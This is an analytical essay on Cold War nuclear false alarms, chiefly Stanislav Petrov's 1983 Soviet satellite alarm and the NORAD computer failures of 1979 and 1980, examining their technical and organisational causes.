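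The grazing view reduced false alarms in two ways, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). A hot plume is easy to pick out against space, where there are few other bright objects, and the atmosphere suppressed reflected sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol believe that the sensor had a filter that let through only a narrow band of infrared light, at either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometers. The exhaust of American missiles consists mainly of hot water vapor and carbon dioxide, which radiate strongly in these bands. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight there. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds therefore lost most of its strength on the way to the satellite, especially at a grazing angle, because it passed through so much of the lower atmosphere.

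The atmosphere blocked the satellite's view of a missile at 2.7 micrometers until the missile had climbed 10 to 15 kilometers, and at 4.3 micrometers until it had reached 30 to 40 kilometers. The designers accepted missing roughly the first minute of flight in exchange for fewer false alarms.

American satellites looked down on the Earth and needed another way to reject reflections. As Forden and colleagues describe it, an American satellite's telescope scanned the visible face of the Earth every ten seconds and divided it into squares about a kilometer wide. The system compared the light from each square with the light from the same square in the previous and next scans. Between scans, a missile would usually have moved into another square, while a sunlit cloud would have barely moved. Soviet engineers could have filtered their data in a similar way on the ground, where they apparently did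 nearly all their processing.

Western analysts usually attributed the grazing view to a lack of Soviet sensors that could detect a plume against the Earth. Podvig thinks practical considerations mattered as much. The alternative was a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator. A geostationary satellite placed to look down on the United States would have been out of sight of any control station on Soviet territory. The early satellites also lasted only about two years on average, too short to justify the more expensive geostationary launch.

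Of the first 13 Soviet early-warning satellites, launched from 1972 to 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a package that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 blew up this way before engineers removed the packages in 1983. One of the 11 was lost in August 1983, about six weeks before the alarm. The software also had persistent problems, according to Podvig, who cites a 1993 memoir by General Yury Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defense troops at the time of the alarm.

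### Petrov's night

The satellite orbits are documented, and Soviet officers have confirmed the false alarm. Most of what is known about the control room comes from interviews Petrov gave years later.

The alarm sounded shortly after midnight Moscow time, three weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then another, and eventually five. Newspapers still take the count of five from Petrov's 1999 interview with David Hoffman of *The Washington Post*, as Sweeney does in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022). A note printed with *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), a reprint of Forden, Podvig and Postol's article on the alarm, summarizes the interview. Petrov recalled that he and his crew were in shock for 15 seconds. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," he told Hoffman, and he judged the report false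 less than five minutes after the alert began.

His main reason was the number of missiles. His superiors had repeatedly told him that the United States would begin a war with a massive strike. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." He also distrusted the satellite system because it was new and he knew it had flaws.

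A third, less certain reason is that the crew members watching satellite images on monitors, probably those from the second channel, did not confirm any launches. Petrov said in some interviews that this helped him decide, but in others that he had been forbidden to use what the monitor operators told him. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a skeptical article from a Moscow policy institute, treats these changes as a sign that he embellished the story. He may also have misremembered, since he was describing a few minutes of confusion many years later. His point about the five missiles is better attested, because Forden and colleagues and the popular accounts all report it.

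Ground radar probably played no part in Petrov's decision. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) mentions that it showed nothing unusual, and popular accounts often list this among his reasons. But Soviet radars could not have detected an ICBM until some 20 minutes after launch, and Petrov decided within five, so the screens would have been empty at that point whether or not missiles were on their way.

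Petrov's inference was sensible but partly a guess, because he also could not know that an attack would have to be large. In their discussion of a 1995 Russian alarm, Forden and colleagues describe how an attacker might explode a few warheads at high altitude to blind the radars before the main strike. Five missiles could in principle have served this purpose, although missiles from silos in Montana would have been an odd choice, since missiles from submarines could arrive much sooner.

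### The sun, the clouds and the satellite

Forden and colleagues worked out the probable cause of the alarm from the positions of the sun and the satellite, which they identify as Cosmos 1382. They write that nine Oko satellites had been placed in orbit to take turns watching the United States, though Podvig counts only seven working that month. Cosmos 1382 was just reaching the highest point of its orbit. Northern Europe, below it, was dark, and the line between night and day ran across the North Pole. A line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field, would have met the sun at the moment the alarm went off.

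Any scattered high clouds over Malmstrom would have been above most of the air that normally absorbed reflected sunlight. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so only a little of it reaches any one place. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors and sent much more light toward the sensor. The system would have registered this light as a missile plume. As other clouds began to reflect the sun, it reported more launches.

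The satellite, the missile field and the sun cannot have been in a straight line. The alarm came shortly after midnight in Moscow, which was early afternoon in Montana, where the sun was well up in the southern sky and the satellite was low in the north. The three were probably in line only on a map, with sunlight coming over the missile field toward the satellite. A level mirror would have reflected that light well above the satellite, so if clouds did cause the alarm, they cannot have reflected it that way.

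The explanation is an inference, and Forden and colleagues call it a guess. They can calculate where the satellite and the sun were, but they cite no weather record for Malmstrom and no data from the satellite.

Russian testimony gives some support to the reflected-sunlight explanation. Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general whom PIR Center consulted, recalled that the duty officers were inexperienced and could not have expected "such an effect," which suggests a natural phenomenon, though he did not say which one. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on the GlobalSecurity website, attributes the alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds but gives no source for that entry. Podvig's 2002 history attributes it to software that could not handle reflected sunlight, but it refers to an analysis by Forden and so is not independent confirmation. None of the Russian accounts proposes a different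 cause, so reflected sunlight remains the best explanation.

It is less clear why the system was unprepared for the reflections. Forden later suggested that this may have been the first such alignment since the system became operational in 1982, but Oko had already been through at least the March 1983 equinox. The alarm probably depended on the clouds as well as the date. The designers had meant to guard against reflections by having several satellites watch at once, but Forden and colleagues mention only Cosmos 1382, so it is unclear whether a second satellite had the missile field in view and detected nothing.

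### Who else received the alarm

Petrov told Hoffman that the alert had already gone automatically to the headquarters of the General Staff. Forden and colleagues thought this was possible, because officers there seem to have been calling him for more information. His account also fits Podvig's general description of the system, in which the computer sent an alarm up the chain of command automatically, especially if it had detected more than one launch.

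The list on the GlobalSecurity website contradicts this. According to the list, the satellite data reached the command post of the early-warning system, but no false warning went on to the headquarters that the post was supposed to notify. The distinction seems deliberate, because the list also includes earlier alarms that did go out. On July 30, 1978, for example, a radar station near Irkutsk detected a planned Chinese missile test. The software sent an attack warning to the other headquarters for 25 seconds, until it calculated that the missile would land in China. To save computer memory, the programmers had given the software a simplified outline of the protected territory that did not match the real border.

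The two versions may describe different messages. The General Staff could have received the raw satellite alarm automatically, while the command post never issued the formal warning it would have sent if its officers had confirmed an attack.

Forden's later account, in which Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, is harder to accept. Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he called his superiors after two minutes and reported that the alarm was false and the computer had failed. If the system had already sent the alert up the chain of command automatically, he could not have stopped it by staying silent, but he could have told the recipients not to believe it.

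### How much Petrov mattered

Petrov later became known as the man who saved the world. A biography on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says he defied military protocol and quotes a description of his choice as "the most important decision of all time." PIR Center describes the night as routine and says the media turned it into a legend.

PIR Center's best argument is that Petrov had no authority over missiles. His job was to monitor the satellites and report, and several levels of command stood between him and anyone who could order a launch. Petrov once described a red button at the control post, under a sealed metal cap and with no wires connected to it, but Lata denied that there had ever been one. Since the button Petrov described was not connected to anything, the disagreement bears more on his reliability as a witness than on his authority.

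In January 2006, when Petrov received an award in New York from the Association of World Citizens, Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar argument. It said that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to use nuclear weapons required confirmation from several systems. Petrov certainly could not have started a nuclear war by himself, but it is less certain that he could not have prevented one.

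The requirement for confirmation is more doubtful. According to PIR Center, the main warning center would have checked the alarm against other sensors, which a footnote identifies as over-the-horizon radars, before informing the leadership. But those radars never worked well enough to matter, and the ordinary ones could not have helped for about 20 minutes. Podvig (1994) notes that the Soviet Union meant to use satellites and radars as two independent layers but could not do so strictly because it never completed the radar network. During those 20 minutes, the officers above Petrov would have had no better evidence than he had, and they were further from the satellite data.

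Lata also claimed that Oko was still in trial operation and was not connected to the system for controlling nuclear forces. If so, the alarm would have been much less dangerous. In Podvig's chronology, however, the military formally accepted the system and put it on combat duty in 1982. Lata may have meant that engineers were still correcting its faults, which is consistent with both accounts.

Sources also disagree on whether Petrov broke any rule. Forden and colleagues describe his center as responsible for validating satellite warnings before forwarding them, which would mean he was doing his job when he called the alarm false. PIR Center says he only had to report the signal, not analyze it. By that account he went beyond his duties, but he still reported promptly. Neither account supports the popular picture of an officer who disobeyed an order to launch or hid an attack from his superiors.

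Petrov's judgment still mattered because his report gave senior officers an early and correct assessment from the people who knew the equipment best. The computer had classified the reflections as launches, and the system's designers had taken pride in having computers rather than people assess the satellite data. Telling senior officers that the computer was wrong took some courage, since he had no independent proof.

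It is not clear that Petrov alone prevented a war. His superiors would also have known that only five missiles had been reported, and the radars would later have detected none of them. Soviet leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions before firing anything. Bruce Blair, however, thought that leaders who were told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to respond would decide to retaliate. Petrov himself was modest about his role, and an interview he gave to the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* is headlined "Did I save the world? It was a work episode."

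### The inquiry

Investigators examined the alarm and Petrov's conduct. Petrov believed they wanted a scapegoat, because blaming human error was easier than admitting that the military had rushed flawed equipment into service. He was not the only one blamed. According to a semi-official Russian history, the minister of defense had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. The same history dates the alarm to July 1983, probably by mistake.

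Petrov said that Votintsev at first praised him and promised him a reward, but that he then received a reprimand for not recording the incident in the duty log. Votintsev later acknowledged that Petrov had acted correctly. Votintsev's own career did not suffer. He became a Hero of Socialist Labor, one of the highest Soviet honors, in February 1984. He stayed in command until 1986, according to the memorial volume *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility") (Поздеев, 2019).

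Petrov gave several reasons for leaving the military, including his wife's health, the late entry in the log and the search for a scapegoat. PIR Center claims he actually left because he had disclosed the events of that night without permission, but it gives no date for the disclosure and cites no document. It also says the incident was first mentioned publicly in a 1993 interview with Votintsev, so if Petrov lost his post for talking, he must have talked privately. The reprimand is more credible than any single explanation of his departure.

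### A second viewing angle

On March 29, 1984, six months after the alarm, the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1546 into geostationary orbit. By May it was in position over the Atlantic at 24 degrees west. It was the same type as the other Oko satellites and also viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, but from a different direction. Because it stayed fixed relative to the Earth, it could watch the fields continuously.

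Forden and colleagues regard the new satellite as consistent with their explanation of the alarm. The sun can line up with the missile fields and a satellite over northern Europe without lining up with one over the Atlantic, so both satellites should detect a real launch, but usually only one should pick up a reflection. In their main article, they claim that two satellites in different places are much less likely to produce the same false alarm at once. In their account of Petrov's night, they go further and write that one of the two views would "certainly" be free of reflections at any moment. This is too strong, because the geostationary satellite was itself vulnerable to direct sunlight and to reflections from clouds, as Podvig points out.

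The alarm may not have prompted the launch of Cosmos 1546. The Soviet Union had tried to put an early-warning satellite into geostationary orbit as early as 1975. In 1981 it registered seven geostationary positions, including the one at 24 degrees west, and its application gave 1982 as the starting date for the first four. Cosmos 1546 was therefore part of a plan already running late. The alarm may have given the military another reason to proceed or made the launch more urgent, but the timing alone does not establish this.

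Engineers also changed Oko's hardware and software to filter out rare reflections, according to Forden and colleagues. Oko's data was processed on the ground, which helped because it gave the engineers a detailed record of how the Earth looked in infrared at different times. American satellites discarded most of this information in orbit. Reflections remained a concern, and Forden (2008) gave them as the reason Russia watched the American missile fields from two very different directions.

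## Technical failure: faults, missing checks and misread signals

The technical explanation is that defects in equipment and design caused these alarms, and that better engineering would have prevented them. It has considerable support, since engineers found a likely defect behind each alarm and changed the equipment afterward. How much it explains depends on whether those changes made false alarms less likely in general or only kept the same fault from recurring.

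### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who build dependable computer systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until a particular input activates it, and many errors never cause a failure.

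| Alarm | Fault | Error | Failure of the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A connection between a test and the live warning system (what set it off is unknown) | Simulated missiles among the live warning data | NORAD's computers reported a mass attack |
| June 1980 | A chip that failed intermittently, in a system that did not check its messages | 2s in place of zeros in the missile counts | Command posts received reports of as many as 2,020 missiles |
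| September 1983 | Probably a detection system that did not allow for strong reflections from high clouds | Reflections classed as missile plumes | The satellite system reported five launches |

The sequence repeats at each level of a system, because the failure of one part is a fault in whatever depends on it. In June 1980, the failed chip put a wrong bit into NORAD's small communications computer. That computer then put a wrong digit into a message, which caused SAC's screen to show missiles that did not exist. The sequence stopped with the officers, who did not believe the screen. Hart and Goldwater could argue that the "total system worked properly" even though the equipment had failed, because they counted the people as part of the system.

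In November 1979, valid test data entered NORAD's live system. A check for damaged messages would have passed the data because they were intact. To keep them out, NORAD needed either a reliable label marking them as simulated or a physical gap between the test and live systems. Avižienis and colleagues use "vulnerability" to mean an internal weakness that lets an outside disturbance do harm. NORAD never identified the disturbance, but it could still remove the vulnerability by moving its tests to a separate site.

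The June 1980 alarms began with a random hardware fault, but the Pentagon also blamed "faulty message design," according to the National Security Archive. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called it a grave oversight to send such critical data without standard error checks, and thought the alarms could equally count as examples of bad hardware design.

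The simplest of these checks is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of 1s in a group even. The digit 0 is 0000 in binary, so its parity bit is 0. If a fault changes 0000 to 0010, which is the digit 2, the group has an odd number of 1s and the receiver can reject it. But this works only if the sender calculates the parity bit before the fault occurs. If a computer turned the 0 into a 2 before calculating the parity bit, it would send a false message that passed the check. NORAD therefore also needed software to compare each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it.

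The September 1983 false alarm may have happened without anything being broken. A system can meet its specification and still fail its users because the specification left something out. Borning considered this the hardest problem in building complex systems. On October 5, 1960, for example, NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty because the radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system. A mathematical proof that the program was correct would not have prevented this, since such a proof shows only that a program matches its specification.

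The Soviet case is less certain. Podvig describes documentary evidence about Soviet nuclear incidents as virtually nonexistent, and most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Oko's designers knew about reflected sunlight and had chosen the satellites' viewing angle partly to avoid it. If reflections did cause the alarm, the designers may not have foreseen how bright they could be in that alignment. Or they may have foreseen it but written software that handled it badly, which would be an ordinary programming error.

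### Setting the threshold

A warning sensor measures something, such as the brightness of a spot of infrared light, and its designers have to choose a threshold above which the system treats the measurement as a possible missile. With a low threshold, the system will detect faint or partly hidden launches but also respond to many reflections and fires. Raising the threshold will exclude most reflections and fires, but the system may then miss a launch. Because moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, designers can reduce both only with better evidence, for example from a more selective filter or another sensor.

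The American system favored sensitivity. Routine missile display conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to about twelve in the first half of 1980, and evaluations of possible threats also became more frequent. The reason is unclear, but new radars may have contributed, because the posts also held routine calls when someone moved or reconfigured a sensor.

The 147 evaluations of possible threats over those 18 months are a better measure of how often a sensitive system flags events that are not attacks than the routine calls, which were not false alarms. None of the 147 turned out to be an attack, and only four events led to a threat assessment conference.

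These numbers are also of little use for judging computer faults, because Hart and Goldwater attribute all the routine calls to something the sensors had actually detected or to changes in the sensors. False data from computers and communications equipment was a separate problem, which NORAD's spokesmen thought might occur two or three times a year. Raising the detection threshold would not have prevented the alarms of November 1979 or June 1980, because no sensor had detected anything.

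Nearly every warning of a very rare event will be false, even if the detector is good. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack is one in 100,000 on any day, and that the command posts evaluate a false indication every five days. They would then evaluate about 20,000 false indications for every real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning would almost always be right, but he would also dismiss the warning of a real attack.

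The right threshold therefore depends on the action it triggers. A telephone call among duty officers disrupts little, so the posts could hold thousands of them. Starting bomber engines is more disruptive, though crews can shut them down again. Launching missiles on a false warning would be catastrophic and irreversible, so a launch requires much stronger evidence than a call or an engine start. Until June 1980, SAC used nearly the same threshold for starting engines as for making a telephone call.

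### When two checks share a cause

One way to get stronger evidence is to require two sources to agree. Suppose that two warning channels each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years. If their errors are independent, the chance of both giving a false alarm on the same day is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The two alarms would fall on the same day about once in 2,700 years, and they would also have to overlap to confirm each other. If each lasted ten minutes and could begin at any time of day, they would overlap on about one in 72 of those days, or once in nearly 200,000 years.

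The multiplication is valid only if an error in one channel does not make an error in the other more likely. Suppose both channels pass through one processor, which causes a tenth of each channel's false alarms. It will corrupt both channels on one day in 10,000, so they will give a false alarm together about once every 27 years. This is 100 times the rate in the first calculation, and the two alarms will usually occur at the same moment. Improving the sensors would hardly reduce joint false alarms, because the processor now causes nearly all of them. Avižienis and colleagues use the term common-mode failures for failures that result from similar errors. Such errors usually have a common cause.

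NORAD's small communications computer was a shared processor of this kind. On June 3, 1980, SAC's screen showed missiles launched from submarines and then from silos, and later the Pentagon's screen showed missiles too. All these warnings came through the same computer, but somebody could have mistaken them for independent confirmation because they concerned two kinds of missile and appeared at two command posts.

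The message format created another link between things that should have been separate, because a fault in the line check could produce a warning.

The direct feeds from the satellites and the Pave Paws radars bypassed the faulty computer, so they remained partly independent of it, though BMEWS had no such feed. They would have supported the false warning only if something else had gone wrong at the same time. The chip also sent different numbers to different posts, which Avižienis and colleagues would call an inconsistent failure, and this helped the officers recognize the fault. If every post had received the same plausible numbers, the officers would have had to rely much more on the direct feeds.

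Borning thought the satellites and radars were very unlikely to give false alarms together under normal circumstances, but he warned against trusting very small probabilities calculated for supposedly independent systems. His example was the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a fire in a single cable tray in 1975 disabled many of the redundant safety systems because their cables ran through the same place.

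Borning had a similar objection to a proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin, who wanted the United States to be able to launch about 50 Minuteman missiles on the evidence of several infrared satellites, without waiting for radar. Garwin calculated that random noise would almost never imitate the coded launch order. Borning accepted the calculation but thought it misleading, because it left out everything else that could go wrong. Using several infrared satellites protects well against one of them breaking down, but much less against a natural phenomenon that looks like a missile to all of them. The Soviet alarm, which Borning did not know about, probably resulted from such a phenomenon.

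Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction for computers. Using several identical machines protects against random hardware faults, because parts usually fail at different times, but not against a consistent design mistake, because every machine has it. Protecting against design mistakes requires separately designed machines, such as NORAD's main and backup computers.

However, separately designed systems can disagree even when none of them is faulty. Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told a House subcommittee on September 26, 1985, that the computers at NORAD and the other three command posts did not process data identically and could reach different assessments from the same data (Bowsher 1985, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). The Air Force had recognized the problem in 1980, but about half the differences remained. A later GAO report warned that they could cause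 momentary confusion about the size of an attack. In June 1980 the officers could reasonably treat conflicting screens as evidence that the warning was false, but this inference is weaker if the screens sometimes disagree about real events.

Requiring two sources to agree also raises the chance of missing an attack. If each source independently misses one attack in 100, almost two in 100 will go unconfirmed. The risk could be much higher in a real attack, because submarine-launched missiles might destroy the radars before they could confirm the satellite warning.

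### What the repairs fixed

The best evidence for the technical explanation is that the defects were specific and engineers could address each one. GAO called the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 "preventable," and the remedies, such as a separate test site and error checks, were mostly well-known techniques. According to Bowsher, fixing the chip and testing problems cost more than $16 million.

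NORAD's computer system also had a lot of room for ordinary improvement. It was conceived in 1968 but did not enter service until 1979. In 1984 NORAD's five largest working computers still belonged to a series designed in the mid-1960s, mainly to process stored jobs in batches rather than respond to live data. Borning was skeptical that such systems could ever be reliable enough, but agreed that modern hardware and software would make NORAD's substantially more reliable.

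But each repair could prevent only some kinds of false alarm. The separate test site kept software tests off the live computers in Cheyenne Mountain, but it would not have prevented the mistake of March 5, 1980, when the computer at a new radar classed a simulated target as real, because that data came from the radar. The new error checks could detect a message that had changed on its way to SAC, but not a false missile report that was transmitted correctly. A second satellite view could help with reflected sunlight, but not with a fault in the software that handled both views.

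GAO considered the computer failures preventable, but said sensors could make false detections again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions." Brown had also warned Carter to expect an unrelated malfunction someday.

Repairs can also introduce new faults. Borning cites an estimate that between 20 and 50 percent of software fixes add a new error. Even at 20 percent, five fixes would have about a two in three chance of adding at least one error, if the chances are independent. Before the first space shuttle launch, a fix for an earlier timing problem left a 1 in 67 chance that the onboard computers would not synchronize when turned on. They failed to synchronize on launch day, which delayed the launch. NORAD may have done better than the estimate, since a contractor auditing its software in 1980 reported in preliminary results that staff kept one kind of direct patch to a minimum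 and controlled it tightly.

Five years after the June alarms, Bowsher testified that NORAD had addressed the deficiencies behind the failures of 1979 and 1980 but that "false events have not stopped." This is good evidence that the repairs did not end false warnings, but it doesn't show that the old faults returned, because his public testimony gave neither the number of false events nor their causes. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. If so, people were reacting less to false warnings than they had before.

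NORAD kept no records of computer faults before June 1980, so nobody can say how much the repairs reduced their rate. Its spokesmen gave the estimate of two or three a year.

Some known weaknesses also took years to fix. If Cheyenne Mountain lost commercial power, the warning computers would be without power for five or six minutes until another source came on, up to a fifth of the 30 minutes an ICBM needs to reach the United States. NORAD expected to finish installing an uninterruptible power supply in November 1985. The Pentagon had promised to replace the computers by 1987, but by the time of Bowsher's testimony it did not expect the new ones before 1992.

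### What testing cannot establish

Borning argued that nobody could have enough confidence in warning systems, because nobody could test them under the conditions that mattered most. He did not try to prove that they would fail. Designers test for problems they anticipate, but the worst problems usually come from events they did not anticipate. In his view, designers find such problems only by running the system for a long time under real conditions. Routine operation soon exposed the mistake about the moon. But a warning system also has to work during an attack and during an international crisis, with both sides on high alert. Creating crises to test it would be unacceptably dangerous, and only a nuclear war would test all of it.

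Even in peacetime, demonstrating that a failure is rare takes a very long time. To be 95 percent confident that a system gives false alarms on fewer than one day in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 days without a false alarm, or more than eight years. For one day in a million, they would need more than 8,000 years with the system unchanged. In practice, engineers calculate such small probabilities from assumptions about how the parts fail, including that they fail independently.

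Exercises and simulations can expose some problems. In a 1977 exercise called Prime Target, only 38 percent of attempts to use the military's worldwide command and control computers succeeded. Borning also retells a story from a book by Daniel Ford, who asked the general in charge of NORAD's combat operations to demonstrate the telephone he would use for a missile attack conference, a type of conference that had never been convened. The general picked up the telephone and nothing happened. He later explained that he hadn't known he had to dial 0 for the operator.

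The effects of nuclear explosions are much harder to test. A warhead exploding high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area. After an American test in the Pacific in 1962, streetlights failed in Hawaii, 800 miles away. The United States stopped testing in the atmosphere the next year, and engineers have since had to rely on simulators, calculations and underground explosions. The physicist Ashton Carter (1985) wrote in *Scientific American* that some uncertainty about nuclear war would remain no matter how good the equipment and training were.

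One response is to build systems that are easier to understand. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* recommends using hardware instead of software where engineers can be surer of the hardware, and excluding technologies, such as AI, whose behavior they cannot assure. It reports that only the most basic security techniques, such as physically isolating critical systems, have worked very well. NORAD's separate test site was a measure of this sort. But missile warning systems can be simplified only so far. Hart and Goldwater thought the task impossible without computers and fast communications, because people could not combine data from sensors around the world quickly enough.

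Borning's argument is strongest for crises and attacks. Daily operation tested how the system handled false alarms in peacetime, and by 1980 the officers had plenty of practice at recognizing them. The June alarms did not test whether they could recognize a real attack that began while they were still sorting out false data, a possibility that worried Hart and Goldwater. Borning was more worried about an error during a crisis, when officers would be less ready to blame the computer, than about an isolated computer or operator error.

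## Organizational failure: procedures, management and learning

Engineers found a likely defect behind each alarm, but earlier decisions had made some of those defects more dangerous. NORAD ran tests on its live computers and checked its communication lines with messages formatted as attack reports. SAC told its duty officers to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. The organizational explanation is that decisions like these, and the management behind them, created the danger.

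### Faults, mistakes and organizations

An organizational failure is a harmful outcome that investigators can trace to procedures, management, training, incentives or a failure to learn. One way to recognize it is to imagine replacing the part that broke with a sound one, or the person who made the mistake with someone equally competent. If the danger would have remained, the cause was probably how the organization had arranged the work.

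On March 6, 1980, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real. Test data had caused the November 1979 alarm four months earlier, yet the equipment still allowed one wrongly set switch to create a false warning. A more careful operator might have avoided the mistake, but another would probably have made it sooner or later.

Eric Schlosser, who wrote a book about nuclear weapons accidents, makes a similar point about a Titan II missile that exploded in Arkansas in 1980 after a worker dropped a tool. ASIS's *Editor's Note* (2017) quotes him as saying "there is an instinct to blame the operator." In his view, a dropped tool could not have thrown a warhead into a field if the system had worked properly.

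Organizational explanations can be taken too far. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) write that organizational factors play a role in almost all accidents. With hindsight, anyone can blame even a faulty chip on management for not buying a better one. It is more useful to call a failure organizational only if the people responsible knew, or could easily have known, about a weakness and had the means to correct it.

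### The 427M program

The November 1979 alarm meets the stricter standard. Senator Gary Hart visited NORAD afterward and asked why anyone had allowed development tests on the 427M computers. According to a NORAD message published by the National Security Archive, the briefers told him that NORAD had recognized the problem and had therefore requested a separate test computer, without success. The failure was mainly in the budget decision to deny that request, rather than in how the test was run.

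NORAD also had to test the system for an unusually long time. In GAO's schedule for the 427M program, final testing lasts 26 months, from about September 1979 to November 1981. NORAD's figure for a typical computer upgrade was six months. NORAD was already using the system for real warnings during this period, so the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 both happened before testing was finished.

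The program was late partly because nobody controlled all of it. Eight contractors worked on it under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The program office was at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts, and NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for the office or its manager to move to Colorado Springs. Program management moved in 1975, but Hanscom kept control of the contracts. Two years later an Air Force review group recommended a single contracting manager, and Hanscom rejected the proposal. At one point NORAD signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that largely duplicated one Hanscom already had with the company. NORAD took over the remaining contracts in September 1979, two months before the first of the large false alarms.

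NORAD also had the wrong computers. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided that NORAD must use the standard machines and software of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System. NORAD had asked for a large scientific computer to track objects in space, and it protested when it got a standard machine instead. The standard software was not suited to real-time work, and adapting it cost NORAD nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of its software resources. NORAD postponed 49 missile warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity, and it tracked most of the more than 4,000 objects in space with less accurate methods than it had planned.

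In September 1980 the Air Force inspector general reported that the 427M program was more than three years late and $80 million to $100 million over budget. He reviewed nine programs to acquire warning sensors and command centers and considered only the 427M and one other to be failures. He mostly blamed the 427M's divided management and the imposed computers, though he thought its size and complexity had contributed.

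### What the inquiries found

A badly managed program does not necessarily produce false alarms. The Senate report and GAO's audit both looked for a connection between the alarms and wider management problems, and neither found much of one.

Hart and Goldwater were disturbed by how the Air Force had divided responsibility for missile warning. SAC managed the sensors, a second command ran the communications, and a third developed new equipment. The Aerospace Defense Command, the American part of NORAD, kept only the command post and the job of interpreting the data. The senators traced this division to ten years of cuts in air defense, during which missile warning had also lost priority even as it became more important. They wanted one commander to manage all the resources, but they found no evidence that the divided command had contributed to the June 1980 alarms.

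They also thought the officers who judged whether an attack was under way should remain separate from those who would respond to it. The June 3 alarm supports this view. SAC was responsible for getting its bombers away in time, so it had strong reasons to act on a doubtful warning. NORAD's officers, who had no bombers to protect, told SAC they had no sign of a launch.

The senators' other complaint was about procurement. The military had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, and a typical improvement to the warning system took five to seven years. Representative Jack Brooks, whose name was on the 1965 law behind these rules, asked GAO to look into this. He wrote that the Senate report had alluded to procurement as a primary cause of the failures. Brooks overstated the senators' case, since they blamed the rules for delays and obsolete equipment, not for the false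 alarms.

GAO could not identify any statute, policy, regulation or directive that had caused the warning failures. It attributed them to errors in operating procedures and to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. The order to use standard computers had bypassed the usual methods for acquiring a system, so GAO could clear the usual procurement process and still blame that order for the program's delays and weaknesses.

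The program's management may have contributed indirectly to the November alarm. Because of delays, NORAD was still testing a system it already depended on, and without a separate computer it had to run the tests on live equipment. The case is weaker for June 1980. The expensive adaptation of the standard software was for the segments that processed warnings and tracked satellites, whereas the June fault was in the communications segment, whose software a contractor had developed. GAO does not suggest that NORAD left out the message checks because it lacked money or computing capacity.

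NORAD's response to information it already had is the better evidence of organizational failure in June. It went back to the faulty configuration after May 28, and on June 6 it tried to reproduce the fault without disconnecting the other command posts. It switched to its backup computer only after the third false alarm.

SAC's controller was following instructions on June 3. Another controller with the same instructions would probably also have sent the crews to their aircraft, even though NORAD had reported no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater considered the step prudent. But SAC already received the direct feeds that its officers had to check under the later rules, so leaving that useful check out of the old instructions saved perhaps a few seconds.

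### Normal accidents

The officials treated these problems as weaknesses they could correct one at a time. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some systems this would never be enough. The book drew on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

A normal accident results from failures that interact in a way nobody foresaw. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, which applies normal accident theory to an aviation accident, explains that interactions among parts matter more than the failure of any one part. Perrow called these accidents normal because he thought they were inherent in certain systems, not because they were common.

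A system is prone to such accidents when it is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little slack to stop or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so trouble in one department rarely spreads to the rest. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators can understand what is going wrong. When a system has both properties, a small failure can spread before anybody understands it.

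Perrow thought the two conditions made conflicting demands on managers. People close to the problem need freedom to use their judgment in a complex system, but in a tightly coupled one they need to follow prearranged instructions at once, because there is no time to discuss them. Hart and Goldwater found a practical version of this conflict in the June alarms. They thought officers would need checklists under the pressure of a real attack, but doubted that anyone could write one for every situation. They also asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between following the list and using their judgment.

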